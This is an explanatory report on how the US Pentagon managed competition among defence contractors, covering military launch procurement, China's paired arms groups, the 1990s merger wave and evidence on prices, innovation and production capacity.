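In the early 1980s the US government intended to launch almost all its satellites on the space shuttle. The Air Force was uneasy about this and in 1985 ordered ten conventional rockets as a backup. They were not ready when the shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986. After a Titan rocket exploded in April and a Delta failed in May, the military had almost no way to launch its heaviest satellites for more than a year.

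In the 1990s the Air Force began developing a cheaper family of rockets, and at first planned to choose one company. In 1997 it decided to support both finalists, Boeing and Lockheed Martin, because optimistic forecasts of commercial launches led it to expect that satellite companies would provide much of their business. In 1998 it gave each firm $500 million towards development and awarded 19 of the first 28 launches to Boeing and 9 to Lockheed Martin.

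The commercial market then collapsed. A 2003 law committed the government to sustaining at least two launch vehicles, or families of vehicles, able to carry any national security payload. In December 2006 the two companies put their rocket businesses into a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA), which kept both the Atlas V and the Delta IV. This satisfied the law, because the law counted rockets and not companies. (A rule requiring two AI models would have the same gap if one developer could supply both.)

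The Air Force now had two rocket designs from one seller, the reverse of the Navy's submarine arrangement. A fault in one rocket would not necessarily ground the other, though both used versions of the same upper-stage engine. But the Air Force had no bargaining power over price. It paid ULA for each rocket, plus roughly $800 million to $1 billion a year for the engineers, factories and launch pads that kept the rockets ready to fly. Wydler and colleagues report that by May 2012 the cost per launch vehicle was 58 per cent above the original projection.

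SpaceX restored competition after developing its Falcon 9 rocket largely for NASA and commercial customers. It sued the Air Force in 2014 for the right to bid on military launches, and the Air Force certified the rocket in 2015. In 2016 SpaceX won its first competitively awarded military launch, for about $83 million, although ULA had declined to bid. Around 2020 the Air Force ended the separate readiness payments and promised about 60 per cent of its most demanding launches to ULA and about 40 per cent to SpaceX.

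In April 2025 the Space Force awarded contracts for the missions it orders from fiscal 2025 to 2029. SpaceX expected 28 missions worth about $5.9 billion, ULA 19 worth $5.4 billion and Blue Origin 7 worth $2.4 billion. Blue Origin still had to certify its rocket. The missions differ too much for these totals to show which company is cheapest.

Having a second launch company has already helped the Space Force, which moved several navigation satellites to SpaceX's Falcon 9 when ULA's new Vulcan rocket ran late. Launch is the only one of the three American cases with separate firms, separate designs and regular competition. SpaceX could enter the market largely because it had other customers, whereas submarine yards have none.

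### China's paired arms groups

In July 1999 the Chinese government split each of its five state arms corporations in two. For years each had been the only supplier in its field (nuclear technology, space, aviation, shipbuilding or ordnance). The government said it wanted to introduce competition and make the companies run more like businesses.

In practice, many of the new groups made different products. One of the two nuclear groups handled reactors and fuel, while the other mainly built power stations. The main fighter manufacturers, at Chengdu and Shenyang, both went to the first aviation group, and the second took helicopters, trainers and smaller transport aircraft. The shipbuilders were divided largely by region, with Shanghai and the south in one group and Dalian and the north in the other.

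The groups overlapped more in some fields. Both space groups made missiles, and yards in both shipbuilding groups built the same classes of destroyer for the Chinese navy. That resembles the division between Bath and Ingalls, but China does not publish its contract prices, so outsiders cannot tell whether the yards bid against each other. Chengdu and Shenyang, which belonged to the same group, offered rival designs for a stealth fighter.

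The Chinese government merged the two aviation groups back together in 2008, the nuclear groups in 2018 and the shipbuilding groups in 2019. Officials wanted to stop duplicating investment and to pool resources for large projects such as airliners. In shipbuilding they also wanted a company big enough to compete with South Korea's yards. The space and ordnance groups stayed separate. The state owned both halves of every pair and was unlikely to let either fail, so the threat of losing an order was weaker than it would be for a private firm. The case is therefore better evidence about dividing a state monopoly than about second sourcing.

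### Objections to guaranteed work

Critics say that a firm with guaranteed orders has little reason to try hard. Dominy and colleagues similarly find that, in weapon development, the prospect of production profits motivates a contractor only while it can still lose them. The destroyer bids of 1989 to 1991 fit this finding well. In 2017 GAO found that costs had risen on eight of 11 ships delivered under six Navy contracts, although the Navy had added more than $700 million in incentives to five of those contracts.

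A buyer can try to guarantee a firm's survival without guaranteeing its profit, as the Navy does with destroyers. This probably helps with price, but it has not kept ships on schedule. Attack submarines and destroyers took five to six years to build in the 2000s and now take nine to ten. Guaranteed work is probably not the main cause of the delays. Labs reports a similar slowdown for aircraft carriers, which only one yard builds, from seven or eight years to ten or eleven. He mainly blames a shortage of experienced workers, but also unfinished designs and late changes by the Navy.

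Another complaint is that legislators protect local jobs and call it national security. When the Navy was deciding which yard should build the first of an improved type of destroyer, Defense News' *Navy, GD Hit Crossroads in Destroyer Negotiations* (2017) quoted an exasperated Pentagon source who asked, "What's more important, building in your district or building the fleet?" When Bath won another destroyer in May 2026, Maine senator Susan Collins announced it, according to Army Recognition's *US Navy awards Bath Iron Works contract* (2026).

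O'Rourke lists a wider geographic base of political support among the arguments for building submarines at two yards, because a programme with more support in Congress is less likely to lose its funding. That helps keep suppliers in business, but it also makes a bad arrangement harder to end. Local interest does not always prevail, though. Congress defended the F-35's second engine for years before giving it up in 2011.

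Critics also warn that temporary support tends to become permanent. The third Seawolf was supposed to keep Electric Boat in work until the next class, but the yard then needed a share of every boat in that class. Congress has given the submarine industry extra money since fiscal 2018, and the Congressional Research Service still lists its effect on the production rate as an open question. The Navy plans to put about $10 billion in total into the construction side of the industry, but Labs found that delays grew slightly from 2025 to 2026.

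One argument for the subsidies is that demand later recovered. If the Navy had closed Electric Boat in 1996 to save about $100 million a submarine, it would probably be worse off today, with only one yard to build its carriers and all its submarines. Support is also sometimes temporary. The Air Force stopped paying ULA to stay ready once SpaceX could do the same work, but it had set no firm end date when the payments began and could not have known that a competitor would appear.

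## Why did the Pentagon encourage its contractors to merge in the 1990s?

While the US Navy was paying to keep a second submarine yard open, the Pentagon was encouraging most of its other suppliers to merge. Its spending on new equipment had fallen by more than half since the mid-1980s, and it did not want to pay for half-empty factories. In 1993 it told the heads of the largest contractors that it could not support them all, and it agreed to pay part of the cost of reorganising the firms that merged. Most of the mergers would probably have happened anyway because orders were falling. In 1998 the government decided that one merger went too far and sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman.

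### Fewer orders, the same factories

The Pentagon's budget peaked in 1985, before the Cold War ended. The Defense Science Board's *Antitrust Aspects of Defense Industry Consolidation* (1994) expected procurement spending to be about 68 per cent lower by 1995. The total defence budget shrank much less, by just over 15 per cent from 1991 to 1996, so equipment makers did far worse than the fall in the total suggests.

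Many contractors had also lost civilian customers. The military's share of American aircraft output rose from 43 per cent in 1977 to 66 per cent in 1985 (Mullins, 2025, *The Myths of the Last Supper*). When military orders fell, these companies had little other work to help pay for their buildings, managers and test equipment. The Pentagon often paid prices based on a contractor's costs, including these overheads, so each weapon became more expensive as the overheads were spread over fewer orders.

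Suppose two firms each have a missile factory with fixed costs of $100 million a year and the capacity to build 100 missiles a year. Labour and materials add $1 million per missile.

| Factories | Missiles ordered | Total cost ($ million) | Cost per missile ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, both full | 200 | 400 | 2 |
| Two, both half empty | 100 | 300 | 3 |
| One, full | 100 | 200 | 2 |

Once the order has halved, closing one factory saves $100 million a year. But the buyer then has only one bidder, and if that firm charges more than $3 million per missile, keeping both factories would have cost less.

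A merger saves this money only if the merged company closes a factory. If it keeps both open, the buyer pays the same overheads and has one fewer firm competing for its orders. The buyer can also cause a factory to close without a merger, by giving the whole order to the cheaper firm. The Defense Science Board thought a winner-take-all contest would almost always be better than a merger between the only two firms in a market. Both leave the buyer with one supplier, but in a contest the buyer gets a price while two firms are still bidding.

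### The dinner at the Pentagon

In 1993 Les Aspin, President Clinton's first Secretary of Defense, invited the heads of the largest contractors to dinner. Norman Augustine, who ran the aerospace company Martin Marietta, sat next to Aspin and asked why they were there. Aspin told him he would soon find out and probably wouldn't like it.

After the meal Aspin's deputy, William Perry, showed them a chart of how many companies the Pentagon expected to be able to afford for each of 16 types of equipment. The number was one for seven of the types and two for another six. Augustine recalled in WBUR's *The last supper* (2023) that the chart stunned him, and that he went back the next day for a copy. He also told a reporter that the dinner had been "the last supper", and the name stuck. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* (1998), a Pentagon study in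 the year of the dinner found that the country needed two makers of fighter aircraft instead of five, and one maker of bombers instead of three.

Accounts of the evening differ on the date and the number of chief executives present. Augustine remembered it as being in the autumn, while the encyclopedia article *Last Supper (defense industry)* gives 21 July. He counted 20 to 25, but the Lexington Institute's *The Next "Last Supper" Will Be The Last "Last Supper"* mentions about 15.

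The accounts also differ on how firmly the Pentagon told the companies to merge. According to the Lexington Institute, Aspin announced that they needed to. Defense News (2016) describes Perry's message as an ultimatum. In Augustine's own, milder account, the officials wanted a smaller industry but told the executives that reorganising it was up to them, not the government. Perry later said of the companies he expected to fail, "We will stand by and watch it happen." The accounts are fairly easy to reconcile if the Pentagon pressed for mergers but refused to choose the partners.

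The Pentagon had already given defence executives this message in 1992, when Donald Yockey, its head of acquisition under President George H. W. Bush, told them that mergers were inevitable and that the Pentagon would not pick the survivors. Mullins thinks the main difference was attitude, since Yockey regretted the mergers and Perry encouraged them.

### Would the companies have merged anyway?

Defence companies had been merging since 1986, and Martin Marietta agreed to buy General Electric's aerospace business in November 1992, months before the dinner. Mergers became more frequent afterwards. GAO's *Defense Industry Consolidation* (1994) counted four large deals in the 16 months to December 1993 and five more in the first seven months of 1994. But orders were still falling, so the timing alone does not show that the dinner caused the later deals.

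Greenfield and Brady (2008), in *The Changing Shape of the Defense Industry*, studied the policy's effect using data from 1962 to 2006. They measured the four largest contractors' share of Pentagon contract awards, which rose from 18.5 per cent in 1990 to 28.1 per cent in 1999. The share tended to rise after the defence budget fell and when companies across the economy were merging. The Pentagon's encouragement of mergers, which they dated from 1993 to 1997, had no statistically significant effect on this share.

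This evidence is weaker than it seems. The policy lasted for only five of the 45 years, and budgets were also falling and mergers were booming in those years, so the policy's effect is hard to separate from theirs. The estimated effect was an increase of about 0.8 percentage points in the first year, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true figure could be zero or two to three times as large.

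Budget cuts do not fully explain the mergers either. In Greenfield and Brady's model, a cut of $100 billion was associated with an increase of only about 0.9 percentage points the following year, and they note that earlier cuts had not set off a comparable wave of mergers. However, the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) cites a study which found that defence mergers averaged $10 billion to $11 billion a year when military spending was falling, compared with $4.5 billion a year during the nine years of growth after 2001.

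The Pentagon probably had more influence over whether the government allowed mergers. Augustine recalled that antitrust officials were making it hard for Martin Marietta to buy the General Electric business. He told Perry that if he really wanted the industry to consolidate, he should get his colleagues in government to cooperate. According to WBUR, they did. Mullins thinks people exaggerate the importance of the dinner, but she accepts that the Pentagon's support may have sped up the mergers and spared some of them an antitrust challenge they deserved.

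### Advice to the antitrust agencies

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission decide whether to challenge a merger, and the Pentagon can only advise them. Until 1994 it often gave them no useful advice. It asked a Defense Science Board task force, led by the antitrust lawyer Robert Pitofsky, how to do better.

The task force found that antitrust law had seldom hindered defence mergers. In 15 years the antitrust agencies had brought cases against three and intervened in a fourth, while clearing or declining to review about 300. The task force left the final decision with the agencies, but advised the Pentagon to present its views as an antitrust analysis, with figures, so that the agencies would take them more seriously.

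As the main customer, the Pentagon knows things that the agencies do not, such as whether two weapons do the same job and whether a firm is likely to bid seriously next time. Past sales can be misleading when the next big contract is years away. The task force also thought that makers of complex weapons were unlikely to collude tacitly, because their designs and costs differ so much. Lyon later used similar reasoning in his work on missiles. The task force was more concerned about mergers between the only two competitors, or between the two with the lowest costs. New firms were unlikely to replace the lost competitor, because weapons are difficult to develop and a shrinking budget offered little reward.

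Companies could defend a merger by pointing to lower costs, but they needed clear evidence and had to show that a less harmful arrangement, such as a temporary partnership, would not save as much. The task force treated most national security claims as efficiency claims too. It made an exception for mergers that would preserve a research team or the ability to increase production quickly, even if they did not lower costs.

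### Who should pay for closing a factory?

Suppose closing the second missile factory costs $150 million in severance pay and moving expenses. The closure saves $100 million a year, but most of that saving goes to the Pentagon if contract prices fall with costs. A company that has to pay the $150 million itself has little reason to close the factory. If it can charge the expense to the Pentagon through its contracts, it loses nothing, and the Pentagon recovers the money in 18 months.

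The Pentagon had always paid its share of the costs when a single company reorganised, according to GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring*. In July 1993 it extended this to mergers. A company that took over another's contracts could charge restructuring costs to any of those contracts whose price depended on the contractor's costs. An official first had to find that the merger would probably reduce the Pentagon's overall costs or preserve a critical capability.

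Congress was uneasy about this and tightened the rule. From 1994, a senior official had to certify that the expected savings were based on audited figures and should lower the Pentagon's overall costs. For mergers after September 1996, the savings had to be at least twice the costs, or just more than the costs if the merger preserved a critical capability.

GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998), published in December of that year, gives the Pentagon's estimates for seven mergers.

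| | Expected, 1993–2000 ($ million) | Reported by the end of 1997 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 4,118 | 2,462 |
| Costs paid | 856 | 315 |
| Net savings | 3,262 | 2,148 |

GAO's *Defense Restructuring Costs* (1997), which covered five mergers, found savings of nearly $2 for every dollar spent. The merger of Lockheed and Martin Marietta accounted for nearly two-thirds of the net savings reported by 1997. By then the Pentagon had counted over half of the savings it expected from that merger but had paid only about an eighth of the costs, so the final results were likely to look worse than the early ones.

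Some of the savings would have happened without a merger. Lockheed Martin attributed the loss of 1,153 support jobs in its missile and space business in 1995 to restructuring, but Lockheed had planned before the merger to cut 849 jobs there that year. GAO thought this might have inflated the savings by $170 million. The merger still easily passed the test for payment.

GAO was satisfied that the closures had cut the companies' operating costs by hundreds of millions of dollars, but neither it nor the companies could say how much of the savings had reached the Pentagon through lower prices. The Navy, for example, bought 25 pieces of test equipment from Martin Marietta at $1,246,230 each, about 2 per cent less than before the merger, but some of that reduction could have come from the learning curve.

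The Pentagon also missed savings because its contract prices were slow to reflect them. Companies took an average of 21 months after announcing a merger to include the savings in the overhead rates used to price contracts. In that time, the Pentagon awarded them more than 600 fixed-price contracts and contract changes, worth about $3.9 billion. Contracting officers could have added clauses allowing the Pentagon to reopen the price later, but they rarely did. One such clause cut $1.8 million from a $48.5 million howitzer contract.

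Critics called the policy "payoffs for layoffs", because much of the money paid for cutting jobs. The Republican senator Charles Grassley and the left-wing independent Bernie Sanders were among the members of Congress who requested GAO's *Defense Contractor Restructuring* (1998). Lockheed's earlier plans show that some of those jobs would have gone anyway. But the Pentagon would have kept paying for unused factories if nobody had closed them. Some of the money also went on services to help laid-off workers find new jobs, though GAO could not determine whether these worked.

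### How five large companies emerged

The main mergers and purchases were as follows.

| Company | Main changes |
|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | Lockheed bought General Dynamics' fighter business in 1993. Martin Marietta bought General Electric's aerospace business in 1993 and General Dynamics' space launchers in 1994. The two merged in 1995 and bought most of Loral, an electronics company, in 1996. |
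| Northrop Grumman | Northrop bought Grumman and Vought Aircraft in 1994, then Westinghouse's defence electronics business in 1996. |
| Boeing | Bought Rockwell's defence and space businesses in 1996 and McDonnell Douglas in 1997. |
| Raytheon | Bought E-Systems in 1995 and the defence businesses of Texas Instruments and Hughes in 1997. |
| General Dynamics | Sold its missile, fighter and space launch businesses from 1992 to 1994, kept its tanks and submarines, and bought Bath Iron Works in 1995. |

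General Dynamics at first shrank, and the businesses it sold strengthened several of the other big contractors. For example, it sold its missile business to Hughes in 1992, and that business passed to Raytheon five years later. Air & Space Forces Magazine's list of the five big survivors in 1998 included Litton, an electronics and shipbuilding company that Northrop Grumman later bought, but not General Dynamics.

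The mergers concentrated the top of the industry much more than the rest. The four largest contractors increased their share of awards in the 1990s, but Greenfield and Brady found that the share of those ranked fifth to fiftieth mostly declined.

### Why the government opposed the Northrop Grumman deal

In July 1997 Lockheed Martin, the Pentagon's largest contractor, agreed to buy Northrop Grumman, the third largest. On 23 March 1998 the Justice Department, with the Pentagon's support, sued to stop the deal, which was the largest merger the US government had ever challenged.

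The government's simplest objection was that the two companies were the only competitors for several kinds of equipment. The Justice Department's *Verified Complaint* lists radar that gives early warning of distant aircraft, systems that jam heat-seeking missiles, and the anti-submarine combat system on Navy destroyers and cruisers. In high-performance military aircraft, the merger would have left only Lockheed Martin and Boeing, which were already partners on nearly every such aircraft in production.

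The other main objection was to vertical integration, in which a company owns its suppliers. Lockheed Martin built aircraft, and Northrop Grumman made radars and other electronics for them. A merged company might choose its own radar even if a competitor's was better or cheaper. It could also overcharge other aircraft makers for its radars. If a radar normally sold for $10 million and the merged company charged Boeing $15 million, Boeing would have to raise its bid for an aircraft by $5 million. Lockheed Martin could then raise its own bid by almost as much and still win.

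Vertical integration matters most when the Pentagon has only one prime contractor left. Garamone, of the American Forces Press Service, gives the example of a tank maker that also makes its own engines, guns and sights. If no other company builds tanks, firms can compete only to supply the parts, and this company would not need to buy any from outside. Augustine himself had warned in 1996 that large contractors could shut out independent suppliers in this way.

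The merger would also have created a conflict of interest. Northrop Grumman's Logicon division tested and evaluated equipment for the military, including Lockheed Martin's, so Lockheed Martin would have been judging its own work and seeing its competitors' confidential information.

The companies offered to sell businesses worth up to $1 billion. They said the merged firm would then supply less than a quarter of the electronics the Pentagon bought, as CNNMoney's *Lockheed calls off merger* (1998) reports. This was a weak answer to the complaint, because a company can supply a quarter of all defence electronics and still be the only maker of a particular radar, and the Pentagon cannot use sonar in that radar's place to detect aircraft.

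Many in the industry thought the government had changed its mind without warning. William Cohen, by then Secretary of Defense, said at the Justice Department's *Press Conference Regarding the Proposed Lockheed-Northrop Merger* (1998) that the policy was the same but the market was more concentrated than four years earlier. His account is at least partly true. The Defense Science Board had warned in 1994 about mergers that would leave a single supplier. The Pentagon had not objected in the same way to Boeing's purchase of McDonnell Douglas because it did not create the same vertical problems. But by 1998 the government had also begun to pay much more attention to vertical integration.

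Lockheed Martin dropped the deal on 16 July 1998, so no court ruled on these arguments. Jacques Gansler, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, had predicted that Northrop Grumman could do well on its own for at least the next five or six years. It did, and it is still one of the largest American contractors.

### Spare capacity or lost rivals?

Supporters of the mergers say the Pentagon had no better choice. Augustine argued that ten strong competitors would have been best, but that the real choice was between ten weak ones and two strong ones. Clark (2022) adds in *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security's—Not Competition's—Sake* that large, diversified companies can better survive unpredictable military budgets, so a merger can keep a supplier in business. If a company was going to fail anyway, a merger might at least save its designers and factories.

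This argument is strongest where each firm had one factory and there was only enough work for one factory. Where two firms had several factories each, both could have closed some and remained competitors. The Pentagon already paid for such closures before 1993. But each smaller company would still have had to pay for its own managers and designers, and might not have won enough work to keep them.

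Critics say the policy treated rival companies as spare production capacity. The government can pay for another production line fairly quickly, but a new company also needs experienced designers and a reason to enter the market. The Defense Science Board's warning that new firms rarely enter therefore also applied to the mergers the Pentagon supported. Perry came to share some of these doubts and later said he would have preferred a larger number of smaller companies.

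The Pentagon was also relying on a forecast that most wars would end before extra aircraft, ships or tanks were ready. Gansler held this view in 1998, and CBO had said much the same about submarines. But he expected the country to need more munitions and spare parts in an emergency, and hoped that factories serving both civilian and military customers would supply them. If he was right, a second half-empty tank or aircraft factory was mostly a waste of money. However, none of the restructuring estimates included the cost of a shortage if he was wrong, which would have to be weighed against the savings from closing the factory.

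## What did the mergers do to prices, innovation and production capacity?

The mergers of the 1990s left the Pentagon with fewer bidders, so it awarded more of its contracts without real competition. Economists have found no clear sign that this made weapons more expensive, and there is little good evidence about innovation. Production capacity did shrink. The war in Ukraine and the 2026 war with Iran both exposed shortages of munitions, but small orders and the difficulty of entering the business probably explain these shortages at least as much as the mergers do. Some of the worst bottlenecks are in parts such as rocket motors, which competing missile makers buy from the same one or two suppliers.

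### Counting the contractors

In February 2022 the Department of Defense reported that 51 aerospace and defence prime contractors had become five. It also counted the American contractors for ten kinds of equipment.

| Equipment | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Expendable launch vehicles | 6 | 2 | 2 |
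| Tactical wheeled vehicles | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Helicopters | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Strategic missiles | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Torpedoes | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The columns add up to 62, 31 and 25, counting a company once for each row it appears in. Most of the reduction therefore came by 1998, when the big mergers were over, but for warships half of it came later.

The figure of 51 is less reliable. The department's source is the Aerospace Commission's *Final Report* of 2002, which charts the businesses that the five companies had absorbed over 20 years. The chart names about 75, including Cessna and Gulfstream, which mainly build civilian aircraft. It also lists General Dynamics' fighter, missile and space businesses separately from General Dynamics, although they belonged to one company in 1990. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What's Left of the Defense Industry* likewise describes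 roughly 75 companies in 1980 becoming five by 2001.

In 1998, Air & Space Forces Magazine put the number of defence companies in 1984 at 51, including major subcontractors. The Department of Defense gives the same number for 1993 and calls them all prime contractors. Whichever date is right, the Pentagon never had 51 companies bidding for the same work, and even in tactical missiles it had 13.

The counts by type of equipment are more useful, but they have errors too. The department lists Boeing and Hughes as separate satellite makers in 2020, although the commission's chart shows that Boeing had already absorbed Hughes's satellite business. It lists Boeing and Lockheed Martin as two suppliers of expendable launch vehicles, although they had sold their rockets through one joint venture since 2006. Acquisition Talk's *What's missing from analysis of competition in the defense industry?* points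 out that limiting the category to "expendable" vehicles excludes SpaceX, whose rockets are partly reusable. It also names makers of high-performance drones, such as Kratos and General Atomics, that are left out of the aircraft count but could plausibly compete for some of the same work.

### How much the Pentagon still buys by competition

In fiscal 2020, the Pentagon awarded 50.1 per cent of its contracts by value through competition; the ten-year average was 54.2 per cent. By number of contract awards and changes, the competitive share is above 90 per cent. The two shares differ because many companies can cut grass or serve food at a base, while a spare part for an old aircraft may have only one maker. For major weapons and equipment, the competitive share by value has usually been between 15 and 40 per cent.

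These figures do not show a collapse in competition after the mergers. The competed share was also 54 per cent by value in the data that the economists Rodrigo Carril and Mark Duggan used for 1985 to 2001, although the definitions may not match exactly. But an average over everything the Pentagon buys could easily hide a fall in the markets where the merging companies sold.

Acquisition Talk doubts that the competed share is a useful measure of competition. A buyer can get a good deal while negotiating with only one company if it is free to go to another, and a formally open contest may attract only one serious bidder. Bids are slow and expensive to prepare, and the government routinely reimburses established contractors for the expense, while newcomers usually have to pay it themselves.

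### Did prices rise?

Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, isolated the effect of the mergers by comparing markets that the mergers affected to different degrees. They divided Pentagon purchases into 97 categories and studied four big mergers: Northrop with Grumman, Lockheed with Martin Marietta, Boeing with McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon with the defence businesses of Hughes and Texas Instruments.

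A merger reduces competition in a market only if both companies sell there. Before Lockheed and Martin Marietta merged, Martin Marietta had 21 per cent of sales of guns and similar weapons, but Lockheed had almost none, so the merger barely changed competition in that market. In guided missiles, Lockheed had 22 per cent and Martin Marietta had 5 per cent. If mergers affect how the Pentagon buys, missile contracts should have changed more than gun contracts.

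Carril and Duggan measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. It is 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 for a market with many small firms. Two firms with 10 per cent each add 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02, to the index. After they merge, the new firm adds 0.2², or 0.04, so the index rises by 0.02.

The actual index can also rise because one firm invents something better and wins more orders. To keep this from distorting the results, Carril and Duggan used the increase predicted from the firms' earlier market shares.

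They found that an increase of 0.02 raised the share of money awarded without competition or after only one bid by about 7 percentage points. The average share was 42 per cent. The same increase moved about 5 per cent of spending from fixed-price to cost-plus contracts. Under a fixed-price contract, the company pays for any cost overrun. Under a cost-plus contract, the government covers the costs and adds a fee, so the company has less reason to economise.

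As a check, they looked at the markets that the blocked merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman would have affected, and found no similar loss of competition. They also tested large numbers of imaginary mergers. About 4 per cent of these produced a result on competition as strong as the real one, and about 8 per cent produced a result on contract type as strong as the real one, so the finding on contract type is a little less secure.

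The effect on prices is harder to measure because the contract records do not show how many units the Pentagon bought. Total spending fell in the affected markets relative to others, but that could mean lower prices or smaller orders. Carril and Duggan also examined the reported costs of 194 major weapon programmes. After the mergers, the estimated cost of programmes run by the merged companies rose by 1 to 2 per cent relative to other programmes, which is too small to distinguish from no change.

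The margin of error runs from a fall of about 9 per cent to a rise of about 13 per cent, so a substantial increase is still possible. On a $10 billion programme, a 13 per cent rise would be $1.3 billion. If the mergers also made it easier for the remaining companies to charge more, comparing the two groups would miss part of the effect. Carril and Duggan acknowledge this, but they saw no large increase in either group.

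The study is also limited because many of these programmes already had a single producer. The company building the F-15, for example, had no rival for that aircraft before or after its merger. A merger should matter more when companies compete to build the next aircraft, but the study ends in 2001, just before Lockheed Martin's main work on the F-35 began. The study is good evidence that the mergers did not quickly make existing weapons much more expensive, but it is weaker evidence about later weapons.

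Carril and Duggan think the Pentagon's buying power held prices down. In some markets the Pentagon is the only customer, and a company that overcharges this year may hurt its chances in the next competition. In 1998 Eleanor Spector, the Pentagon's director of defence procurement, listed other ways to put pressure on a sole supplier. Officials could invite foreign bids, buy some components themselves and supply them to the contractor, or consider a different kind of weapon for the same job. The Air Force had considered such an alternative when it compared the C-17 transport with existing aircraft.

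The Department of Defense likewise noted in 2022 that studies had found no strong link between consolidation and programme prices. Evidence on contractor performance is mixed. *What does consolidation mean for performance?* (Sanders and Huitink, 2018) found that the government was more likely to terminate contracts in concentrated markets, while Carril and Duggan found that concentration led to fewer terminations or made no difference. Terminations are a rough measure of performance, since the government may cancel a contract because it no longer wants the product.

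### Is the defence market unusually concentrated?

In *Effective Competition and Market Concentration in the Defense Industrial Base* (2023), a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School's research symposium, Edward Hyatt argues that people have overstated the problem. He compared the Pentagon with all other federal agencies combined, mainly from fiscal 2010 to 2019.

The Pentagon awarded between 37 and 56 per cent of its money without competition each year, compared with 20 to 34 per cent elsewhere. But when it did hold a competition, it was less likely to receive only one bid. Its markets were also slightly less concentrated in most years. On the 10,000-point scale of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, both groups usually scored just under 1,500, the level at which the antitrust agencies then classed a market as moderately concentrated.

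Leaving out contracts for research and development services largely reverses the result on concentration. Hyatt also examined five large markets that no single agency dominated. In nearly all of them, the Pentagon's suppliers were more concentrated in almost every year, but only one of the five, drugs and biological products, was highly concentrated.

None of those five markets is for weapons. Four of them are engineering support, two kinds of management support, and information technology. Hyatt chose the five because other agencies buy the same things, and as he puts it, "everyone buys pencils, but only the U.S. Air Force buys F-15s". That is a sensible way to compare agencies, but it leaves out the markets that people worry about most. Three missile makers of equal size would score about 3,300, and a sole maker of tanks would score 10,000. The average is lower because the Pentagon also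 buys a lot of ordinary office and support work.

### Innovation

A company with fewer competitors has less reason to develop something better, but it may have more money and engineers to do it with. Only evidence can show which effect is stronger, and there is little of it.

Greenfield's *The Changing Shape of the Defense Industry and Implications for Defense Acquisitions*, a set of slides on work in progress, compares the four largest contractors' share of Pentagon awards with the amount companies spent on their own applied research. From 1984 to 2003, research spending tended to fall as the four firms' share rose, with a correlation of −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

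This is weak evidence that the mergers caused the fall. Military orders were also shrinking for much of the period, which gave every contractor less money for research and less to gain from it. Mirko Draca argued in a 2012 study, cited by Carril and Duggan, that defence orders increase contractors' innovation. If he is right, research would have declined even without the mergers. Research spending also measures effort, and a company can spend less and still produce better designs.

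Greenfield's productivity figures have a similar weakness. Output per worker in aircraft manufacturing rose as the industry consolidated, but once adjusted for the general rise in manufacturing productivity, it was negatively correlated with concentration. Small orders could also explain this, because a factory that builds fewer aircraft still needs many of the same people and so often becomes less productive.

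The number of companies able to design a military aircraft began falling before the 1990s. Birkler, Bower and colleagues (2003), in *Competition and Innovation in the U.S. Fixed-Wing Military Aircraft Industry*, count 11 prime contractors in 1960 and three when they wrote. The Department of Defense counted eight in 1990. The loss is almost impossible to measure because nobody can know what aircraft the missing companies would have designed.

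### Where the production capacity went

The mergers closed factories. Norman Augustine said the merger that created Lockheed Martin eliminated 14 million square feet of factory space that the company did not need. The closures served the policy's purpose, which was to stop paying for half-empty plants, but they also left less room to expand production if demand returned.

But much of the industry had disappeared before the Pentagon encouraged mergers. Mullins cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, that the number of companies supplying key defence sectors fell by about two-thirds between 1982 and 1987. Defence spending was rising for most of that time. American manufacturers were losing civilian customers to foreign competitors, and defence orders did not make up for the lost sales. In shipbuilding, the government had also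 ended a subsidy that covered half of the cost difference between American and foreign yards.

The government also cut much of its own capacity. From 1990 to 2001, the number of government facilities in the ammunition industry fell from 28 to 13, and contractor facilities fell from 163 to 69. The Army had let its ammunition plants run down after the Second World War and the Korean War, and each time it had to spend money to restore them for the next war. In 1955 its head of ordnance warned that private owners would not maintain such plants because the profits would be too small.

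Mullins also blames a preference for low costs, arguing that "we have the capacity we pay for". Manufacturers adopted "just-in-time" production, in which parts arrive shortly before a factory needs them, so they kept smaller stocks. The Pentagon's contracts did not require spare capacity, and a company that kept some anyway would have had higher costs than its competitors.

Long gaps between programmes have also driven losing bidders out. In 1996 McDonnell Douglas lost its place in the competition for what became the F-35, which helped cause its merger with Boeing soon afterwards. But the company still had the F-15 and F/A-18 to build, and Boeing went on building both for more than 25 years. McDonnell Douglas might therefore have survived alone for longer than people expected.

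The supplier base kept shrinking after the big mergers were over. Hyatt counted 84,009 companies with Pentagon contracts in fiscal 2005 and 51,099 in fiscal 2019, a fall of 39 per cent. Across the federal government, the number fell by 31 per cent. Mergers among weapon makers cannot explain why so many companies stopped selling to other agencies, so the decline probably had a broader cause.

New companies have not replaced those that left, partly because entering the defence market is expensive and the work is often unattractive. A submarine shipyard costs billions of dollars, and Clark also points to the cost of complying with Pentagon rules and of finding people who understand them. The Department of Defense admits that it often orders castings and forgings, the shaped metal parts in almost every weapon, in small and irregular batches. Some of its programmes still supply two-dimensional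 paper drawings, which a modern factory must convert before using. A small foundry can make more money from civilian customers with less trouble.

The Pentagon accounts for about 1 per cent of the microelectronics market, so it would have little influence over chip makers even if none of its weapon makers had merged.

### Two makers of rocket motors

Most of the Pentagon's missiles use solid rocket motors, which burn solid propellant. By 2020 only two American companies, Aerojet Rocketdyne and Northrop Grumman, made the larger motors for military use. The Pentagon had three main suppliers of tactical missiles, but they depended largely on the same two motor makers.

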